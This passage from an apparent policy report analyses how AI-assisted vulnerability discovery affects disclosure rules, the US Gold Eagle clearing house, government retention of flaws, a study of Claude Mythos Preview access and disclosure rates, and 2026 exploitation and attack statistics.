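| Mon 1 March, 09:00 | The researcher reports the flaw | Tell the library's maintainers at once, under the Chinese rule |
| Wed 3 March, 09:00 | China's deadline | Have reported the flaw to the Chinese ministry |
| Mon 8 March, 10:00 | Evidence of an attack arrives | Start the EU reporting process |
| Tue 9 March, 10:00 | EU 24-hour limit | Have sent the early warning to the Dutch team |
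| Thu 11 March, 10:00 | EU 72-hour limit | Have sent the notification, with any request to delay sharing |
| Mon 15 March | The vendor releases the fix | Tell its users |
| Mon 29 March | EU 14-day limit | Have sent the final report |

The Chinese ministry could know about the flaw 12 days before a fix exists and six days before the vendor's first deadline for reporting to the Dutch team. If nobody had exploited the flaw, the vendor would not have had to tell the Dutch team. If the researcher's report had arrived with the evidence of an attack, the first deadline would have been the EU's, after one day instead of two.

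The counter on the EU's platform could also mislead this vendor. If the vendor sends the early warning at noon on 8 March, the platform will show the notification as due at noon on 10 March, 22 hours before the legal deadline.

Other vendors that ship the library may be taking the same steps. The European Commission has issued reporting guidance that covers whether every vendor that uses an exploited component has to report it.

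### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws, under an executive order President Trump issued in June. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it sits within the Treasury Department and has support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. The order also gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) a place, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The NSA both protects government systems and breaks into foreign ones.

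The administration did not name the open-source organisations and infrastructure companies taking part in Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described Anthropic as an expected participant, and noted that the White House had not explained who would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data.

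Gold Eagle collects reports through VINCE, CERT/CC's existing system for coordinating disclosures. Officials promised to stop participants from scanning the same code twice, check the findings, remove duplicates, and have industry and government engineers rank and fix the flaws.

Nobody has to take part in Gold Eagle or fix the flaws it finds. Companies that share information rely on legal protections in a 2015 law, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that Congress had authorised these only until 30 September 2026. An official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal.

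The Washington research institute FDD (2026) argued that federal agencies can keep pace with AI discovery of software flaws only if the government sets priorities centrally for all of them.

### What critics said in August

A month after the launch, experts told Cybersecurity Dive that Gold Eagle could do some good but was unlikely to achieve what officials had promised. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the ISO standards on disclosure, said CERT/CC did not have enough funding for the analysts a programme of this size needs. Without them, reports could wait weeks or months.

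Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor saw no need for the clearing house. He argued that Congress had already given CISA this role, and that the administration should restore the staff it had cut from the agency. Moussouris doubted the choice of the Treasury, which lacks the working relationships that CERT/CC and CISA have with researchers and vendors. But the Treasury does deal with large banks, which were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

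The private sector had also started several similar efforts within weeks. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that another overlapping body doesn't obviously help reduce duplication.

Chainguard's Dan Lorenc thought telling operators about a flaw and what they can do about it was "a really important role for the government". An agency that knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting can help a power company decide which of two urgent fixes to make first. Lorenc thought it was less useful for the government to check findings, because companies had become much better at separating real flaws from invented ones.

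Gold Eagle's results are hard to judge. It was already receiving reports at its launch, and *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reported in August that CISA and the Treasury had released software to validate reports and remove duplicates. In early September, the law-firm briefing *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* still described the programme in terms of its mission. Moussouris had asked the government to measure repair rates and patching times at the start, because otherwise "nobody will know if it helped".

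### Keeping a flaw or disclosing it

US agencies also find and buy flaws, and they use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which to keep secret. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* dates the process to 2010, when it was internal to the NSA. The White House published a charter for the process in 2017, with the National Security Council in charge, according to Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

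Under the charter, an agency submits a flaw for review if neither the vendor nor the public knows about it. A board of representatives from the spy agencies, the military, law enforcement and civilian departments weighs the flaw's value for operations against the danger to everyone who uses the software. If the representatives can't agree, they vote. The NSA runs the secretariat, and the board reconsiders each year every flaw it has kept secret.

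This may have worked when flaws were scarce. Jason Healey, a researcher on cyber conflict, estimated in 2016 that the NSA held only dozens of them, though he had expected hundreds, according to Fortune (2016). He had "moderate confidence" in the figure, which he based on interviews, public documents and budgets.

*After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, September 2026) argues that the coming surge in AI-found flaws demands changes to this process. Michael Daniel knows the process first-hand because he was the White House's cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama.

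Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by November. If US agencies found as many and the board spent half an hour on each, it would need about 3,000 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time meetings.

An annual review is also based on the assumption that a secret flaw is likely to stay secret for a year. Under the old estimate, someone else finds about 6% of secret flaws within a year. At a rediscovery rate of 1% a day, which is within the range implied by Samba's duplicates, someone else finds 97% of them. The agency would then be leaving its country's hospitals exposed to a flaw that others have almost certainly found. Obscure flaws may stay secret much longer, but an agency could at least disclose any that a cheap public model also finds.

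Governments could handle the volume by disclosing flaws by default. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposed writing such a default into law. If agencies asked to keep only 20 of the 6,009 flaws secret, the board could spend a full day on each and finish within a month. But agencies would decide which cases the board sees, so someone independent would have to check what they disclosed.

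When civil liberties groups wanted the government to review every flaw and disclose all of them after a short time, former intelligence officials Matt Tait and Dave Aitel called the proposal "a mindbogglingly terrible idea". Disclosing a flaw does end operations that rely on it, and may help a target work out that it was hacked.

AI may give governments more reason to keep flaws secret. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that technology companies could use AI to find and fix so many flaws that few remain for governments to exploit. Police and spies who use hacking tools to get around encryption would then want to hold on to the flaws they have. But companies working that fast would also fix a secret flaw sooner, so an agency would gain less by keeping it.

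### One collection or many

The three reporting systems collect very different amounts.

| System | What vendors report | Time limit | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Flaws that attackers are using | 24 hours for the first warning | National response teams and ENISA |
| China | Every flaw they learn of in their products | Two days | The industry ministry, which shares it with the police ministry and the national response team |
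| Gold Eagle | Whatever they choose | None | CERT/CC, with further access unclear |

A central body can remove duplicates only if it receives both reports. If finders independently send half of their reports through it, it receives both reports for only a quarter of duplicate pairs, and if they send a fifth, it receives both for 4%. Moussouris likewise said that avoiding duplicate work succeeds only "inside the tent", and Lorenc doubted that finders would go to Gold Eagle first. Removing duplicates works better when maintainers do it, because they see every report about their project, but it takes up their time.

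Moussouris argues that no clearing house can rank patches in a single order that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. It can tell all three that attackers have started using a flaw, and let each decide what to patch first.

Sending reports through a central body before they reach the maintainer adds another queue. If CERT/CC takes three weeks to check a report, volunteer maintainers have nine days left of a 30-day limit that began when the finder sent it. Finders can avoid the delay by writing to the maintainer first and sending the central body a copy.

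The copy still creates a risk. Suppose 1,000 projects each hold five unfixed flaws, and each project has a 1% chance of a break-in during the year. On average, attackers steal 50 flaws. Putting copies of all 5,000 in one store with the same 1% chance adds another 50 on average. If the store attracts enough attackers to raise its chance to 10%, it adds 500 instead. A single break-in at the store would expose all 5,000 flaws at once, too many for maintainers to fix in time.

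Governments have lost such secrets before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows that the NSA had developed and kept secret for years. The WannaCry worm used it the next month and disrupted hospitals across England, although Microsoft had released a fix in March. Moussouris also mentions that CISA left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

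The EU's narrow trigger limits this danger, because its store holds only flaws that at least one attacker already has, and far fewer of them than China's rule or a successful Gold Eagle would collect. Some danger remains because an attacker may have been using a flaw against only one target, and a leak would let others use it against anyone running the software.

Gold Eagle could reduce the risk by recording only the affected product, the versions and a brief description of each flaw, and leaving the code that triggers the flaw with the maintainer. Those details would still be enough to spot many duplicates. Gold Eagle could delete them once a fix is out.

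Agencies that receive reports may have a motive to exploit them, which storage rules don't address. The NSA's director has a place in Gold Eagle, and the agency runs the secretariat that handles decisions about keeping flaws secret. The equities charter exempts flaws that researchers report for timely disclosure, so the board shouldn't be able to hold them back. But the exemption alone doesn't stop an agency from using a reported flaw in the weeks before it is fixed, as critics suspect China's spies of doing. A written ban on such use, with an outside auditor who can see who opened each report, would give vendors a better reason to share. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* ties the programme's success to vendors' trust. Reporting is voluntary, so vendors that don't trust the programme can stay away.

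## Measuring whether defenders are ahead

Moussouris asked Gold Eagle to measure repair rates, and it makes sense to do this for every step from discovery to installation. Finders, CNAs and vendors all publish counts of their own work, but defenders are ahead only if users install fixes for flaws before attackers exploit them.

### What counts as being ahead

Defenders can be ahead on one machine and behind on another. In the earlier example, the browser's users installed the fix three days before attacks began, and the hospital installed it 26 days after. For each flaw that attackers use, a direct measure would be the share of affected machines that already had the fix on the day of the first attack. If 1,000 machines run the image library and 700 have the fix by then, the figure is 70%. For a zero-day it is always 0%, because no fix exists when attacks begin.

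The number of findings or CVE records can't replace this measure. A catalogue grows both when finders remove old flaws before attackers discover them and when programmers write more faulty code. Suppose new records rise from 4,000 a month to 12,000, but attackers still use 60 of each month's flaws. The hospital faces as many dangerous flaws as before, and its staff have three times as many records to sort through.

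At the CVE Program's July forum, Jerry Gamblin argued for judging risk by exploitation and repair rather than by the number of vulnerabilities catalogued. Anthropic's dashboard counts known fixes, but it doesn't show who installed them or whether attackers exploited the flaws first.

### Thirteen firms with access and 267 without

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, has made the most careful attempt so far to measure how AI affects this race. His November 2026 study uses the fact that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to some companies but not others. The group with access consists of Project Glasswing's twelve launch partners (including Anthropic), counted from April 2026, and IBM, counted from May.

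The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join later. The study also uses nine Russian firms, but they add only ten flaws, so in practice the comparison is with China.

For the main result, Mosk compares the six months before the launch with the six months after it, using the equation

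log(1 + N) = α + δ + β × access + error

where N is the number of flaws published in one firm's products in one month. The term α captures the firm's usual level, and δ captures anything that affected all firms that month. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much faster its disclosures grew than those of the Chinese firms.

The estimate of β is 0.784, which means disclosures rose by about 120%. The Glasswing firms had averaged 29 flaws a month each, and the estimate implies about 36 more a month for each firm.

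This is an effect of access only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no clear difference in their trends before the launch, and no effect when testing a false launch date one year earlier. Leaving out any one Glasswing firm changed the estimate only modestly.

A comparison with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, gives a much smaller increase of about 40%. This comparison has to end in May because some of these firms may have received the model when Anthropic expanded the programme in June. It therefore covers only two months of access, and the statistical evidence is weaker.

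The doubling is probably not due to Mythos alone. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February, and when Mosk allows for a separate change from that month, the increase linked to Mythos falls to about 63%. The February change accounts for about another 57%, but the two effects are hard to separate because some partners were already using Mythos in March. The main result is best read as the effect of having the strongest American models, compared with only Chinese ones.

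### More flaws disclosed, and no slower fixes

The extra disclosures were not mainly trivial. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and flaws that attackers can exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled. Missing permission checks and similar mistakes, which no automatic test can confirm, rose about as much as flaws that a crash can confirm.

The flaws also seem to be newly discovered. Those credited to the firms' own teams rose from about four a month per firm to 32. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, whereas publishing a backlog of old reports would have lengthened it. A firm could shorten this time by reserving identifiers later, but that would not explain the rise in internal finds.

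To see whether all this slowed repairs, Mosk looked at 658 flaws reported to vendors between October 2025 and June 2026 by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them on to vendors. Relative to other vendors, the Glasswing firms fixed them no more slowly than before. The estimate has a wide margin of error, but a slowdown of more than about 13% would be hard to reconcile with the data. Linux distributions, whose security teams did not have the model, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for flaws in Glasswing firms' products.

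The Glasswing firms could be "no slower" and still be slow at fixing flaws, because before the launch they had fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports in this sample within 90 days.

The sample also contains only flaws that have been fixed and disclosed. A report that a vendor received in June and was still working on in late October is missing, which makes recent repairs look quicker than they were. The comparison vendors' data has the same gap, so some of the distortion cancels out. The sample would also miss any backlog of flaws that the firms found themselves and have not disclosed. Such a backlog probably exists, because Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, while the study implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all thirteen firms.

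### A smaller share exploited but the same number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk found no detectable change in the number of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms relative to the large firms outside China. Both before and after the launch, the firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

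Both results can be true because the share of disclosed flaws that attackers use depends on how many flaws the firms disclose. Suppose the firms disclose 400 flaws a month and attackers use six, or 1.5%. If the firms disclose 1,200 a month with the model and attackers still use six, the share falls by two thirds, to 0.5%, but the hospital faces as many exploited flaws as before.

The result is still good news, because disclosure could have made things worse. Each of the 800 extra disclosures in the example revealed a flaw that attackers may not have known about. The Glasswing firms' new flaws were no less likely to be exploited than their earlier ones, according to FIRST's prediction scores. Researchers also published working exploit code for more flaws, roughly in proportion to the rise in disclosures. Yet there is no sign that attackers used the additional flaws.

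Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. If he is right, the result could change when AI tools let attackers exploit more flaws at once.

The long-term benefit depends on what attackers would have found later. If they would eventually have found 1% of the 800 extra flaws, each month of searching prevents eight flaws from being exploited, provided that users install the fixes. Those eight might have appeared over several years, so a six-month study can't count them.

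The count is also imprecise because it relies on flaws published in the first two months after the launch, and attackers exploited only about 13 of them. The three-month estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established".

### Why zero-days are the best test

When attackers use a flaw before it is disclosed, even a hospital that installs every update on the day of its release is too late. Research that Mosk cites found such flaws remain unpatched for a median of nine days and a mean of 34 after somebody detects the attack. Defenders can protect everyone only by finding the flaw before attackers do, and a better search tool should help most with flaws of this kind.

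The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that were zero-days fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and 60% relative to the large firms outside China. This decline accounted for most of the fall in the share of flaws that were exploited.

But the zero-day share was almost certain to fall. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody noticed an attack, while flaws found by scanning code have usually never been exploited. Adding hundreds of these flaws to the total therefore lowers the zero-day share, even if attackers have as many zero-days as before.

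If defenders are finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-days should fall, but so far it has not fallen detectably. The Glasswing firms have only about four a month. That makes about eight over two months, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 3 to 14, so even a drop to four would not stand out. Attackers had also developed many of their mid-2026 zero-days before the launch. The number of zero-days over the next year or two will be much more informative than the share is now.

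### Where the outside researchers went

Vendors that find more of their own flaws leave fewer for outsiders who depend on bug bounties for income. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and teams who were credited with finding flaws in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. After Glasswing launched, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had never worked on it, after adjusting for each person's earlier output. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they seem to have switched targets rather than quit.

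This could spread the benefits of Mythos to companies without access, but the effect is small. The 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing code each found an average of 0.02 flaws a month in other code before the launch. Multiplying that rate by two and a half adds about 30 flaws a month across the group, a tiny fraction of the CVE catalogue's monthly growth.

The explanation that AI left less to find is also incomplete. Outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled overall, mostly because of people who had no credits in 2024. If newcomers could still find so much, the experienced researchers may have moved for other reasons, such as lower bounties or more competition from each other. The experienced researchers' reports on Glasswing code had also been gradually falling before the launch.

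An expert who moves from Microsoft's code to the image library may find a flaw that nobody else would have noticed, but the library's volunteers will then have one more report to handle.

### Where the comparison is weak

Anthropic did not choose the thirteen firms at random. They make some of the world's most widely used software, employ large security teams and may have planned to search their code harder in 2026 anyway. The earlier trends reduce this concern, but they can't show what the firms would have done after April.

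China's disclosure rules also differ, but that matters only if the rules or their enforcement changed around the launch, and Mosk found no sign that either had. Published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month.

VulDB, a private database that assigns many of the identifiers for Chinese products, issued 172 of them in April but only 18 in July, and the number recovered in August. The drop lowered the Chinese count just as the Glasswing firms' disclosures were rising fastest, so it probably exaggerates the gap between the two in those months.

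Exploitation is even harder to compare. The median attack on a Chinese product comes to light 175 days after the flaw is published, while the median for the Glasswing firms is the day of publication. Over the study's main period, attackers exploited eight flaws in Chinese products within three months, against 59 at the Glasswing firms. The comparison with large firms outside China avoids this problem but covers less time. The exploited share fell in both comparisons, but the fall is statistically clear after one month in the Chinese comparison and after three months in the other. Such differences are common when so few flaws are exploited.

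The results also provide little evidence about volunteers. Few of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's dashboard have a known fix, so the finding that large vendors haven't slowed down doesn't apply to everyone else.

Finally, Mosk has no data on whether or when customers installed the fixes, so the study can measure whether the Glasswing firms are getting ahead but not whether their customers are. Even if a vendor published a fix before attacks began, the hospital may still have been exposed for months.

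### Exploited flaws in the first half of 2026

Broader counts cover every vendor but have no comparison group. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared between January and June, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of CVE records grew by 45%. Newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of new records, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Much of that fall reflects dilution by the growing number of records, as in the Glasswing study.

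The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day the CVE record came out rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29.0% in 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). It was back down to 23.4% in early 2026. The counts behind these percentages are more useful, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks them down by how long after publication the first evidence of exploitation appeared.

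| First evidence of exploitation | Average half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days later | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days later | 114 | 156 |
| More than a year later | 160 | 148 |
| Total | 442 | 495 |

Slightly fewer flaws were already under attack at publication, but nearly twice as many came under attack in the month after it. One would expect this if defenders were finding more flaws first while attackers were learning from fixes faster. If so, the danger is moving from the embargo to the patch gap, where installing patches faster helps much more than shortening disclosure deadlines.

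That reading is based on a single half-year of data. When Garrity groups flaws by the date of their CVE record, the number exploited by the end of the first month has barely changed, at about 200 compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The timing of attacks may therefore have changed more than their number.

When a CNA is slow to publish a CVE record, the record's date can make attackers look faster than they were. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), Garrity explained that some flaws appear in public advisories before their CVE records come out. If a vendor releases a fix on Monday, attacks start on Wednesday and the record appears on Friday, the flaw looks like a zero-day even though users had two days to install the fix.

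Rapid7 (2026) reported a steeper rise of up to 40% in newly exploited flaws in the second quarter, while high- and critical-severity disclosures doubled from a year earlier to 8,539. Rapid7 counts far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck, so if its second-quarter count was close to the 43 it found in the third, a 40% rise would be only about a dozen flaws. Both companies found that exploitation grew much more slowly than disclosure.

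Attackers do not seem more likely to exploit flaws found with AI than other flaws. Garrity traced 1,061 CVE records to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of exploitation for 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. But many AI-found flaws are not labeled as such, and some of the 1,061 had been public for only a few weeks.

All these counts end in June, when the CVE catalogue grew less than half as much as it did in November. They also predate the autumn reports of AI-assisted attacks.

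### The autumn's attack reports

On 3 November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that cyber incidents could soon rise at an unprecedented rate. But experts had not yet seen exploitation increase along with the number of flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes at length from NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents search a target's systems and try one route after another. They paired it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency,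 threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that security companies were also seeing an increase.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. One of its examples was a forgotten access key, which an agent can now find in minutes. A forgotten key has no CVE record, embargo or patch, so such attacks can multiply even if disclosure works well. When attackers do use old software flaws, the failure is that patches were not installed.

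The agency gave no count, so the size of the rise is impossible to judge. But it does track nationally significant incidents. In the spring, it said it was handling four a week, a rate that had held fairly steady since the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week as nation-state attacks* (2026). An updated number would show whether the extra attacks are causing serious harm or mostly have little effect. The agency says the AI tools are easy to detect, so some of the rise may come from attacks being easier to notice.

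Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in early October.

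One break-in at a cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers, so the 830 reports may represent far fewer separate attacks. But some of the rise is probably real, because about 670 of the reports (80%) would have to be such repeats to bring October down to September's daily rate, and more if September's reports also included repeats. The true total may also be higher, because the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

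The Japanese reports are even less informative about disclosure than the British ones. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the published totals don't show how many, or whether the attackers used a new flaw, an old one or a stolen password. PHP2Shell can't explain the surge, since the first recorded attempt to exploit it came on 17 October, a day after the Japanese count ends.

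The number of attacks can rise while the number of exploited flaws stays flat. If attackers use ten flaws against 20 different companies each, they attack 200 companies. If AI agents let them use the same ten flaws against 100 companies each, they attack 1,000. Researchers have so far judged AI's effect mostly by counting exploited flaws, which would not show this increase.

### Figures worth tracking

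None of these sources gives the share of machines that had a fix on the day of the first attack, but the installation figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that each day the same share of the remaining organisations finish installing a fix, and that half have finished by day 87, the median that Moody's found for flaws in the KEV catalogue. About 2% would then have the fix if attacks begin on day three, and about 21% if they begin on day 30. Automatic updates would raise these figures, but most organisations are clearly behind on the few flaws that attackers exploit early.

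Companies that scan their customers' machines could measure whether fixes arrive before attacks, because they know when each fix arrived and can look up when attacks began. Until they publish that figure, the best substitutes are counts rather than percentages, because any percentage of the catalogued flaws falls as the catalogue grows.

| Measure | Data source | Bad trend | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
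| Flaws exploited by the day of publication | VulnCheck's half-year reports | The number rises | A late CVE record makes a patched flaw look like a zero-day |
| Flaws first exploited within a month after publication | VulnCheck's half-year reports | The number rises | Better detection also raises it |
| Reported open-source flaws with a known fix | Anthropic's dashboard | The share falls | New reports have had little time, and some fixes go unnoticed |
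| Time to install fixes for exploited flaws | Verizon and Moody's | The median rises | A median that leaves out unfinished repairs looks too short |
| Nationally significant incidents | The NCSC | More than four a week | Many incidents have nothing to do with software flaws |
| Reports of unauthorised access | Japan's data protection commission | Monthly reports stay above September's 303 | One cloud break-in can produce many reports |
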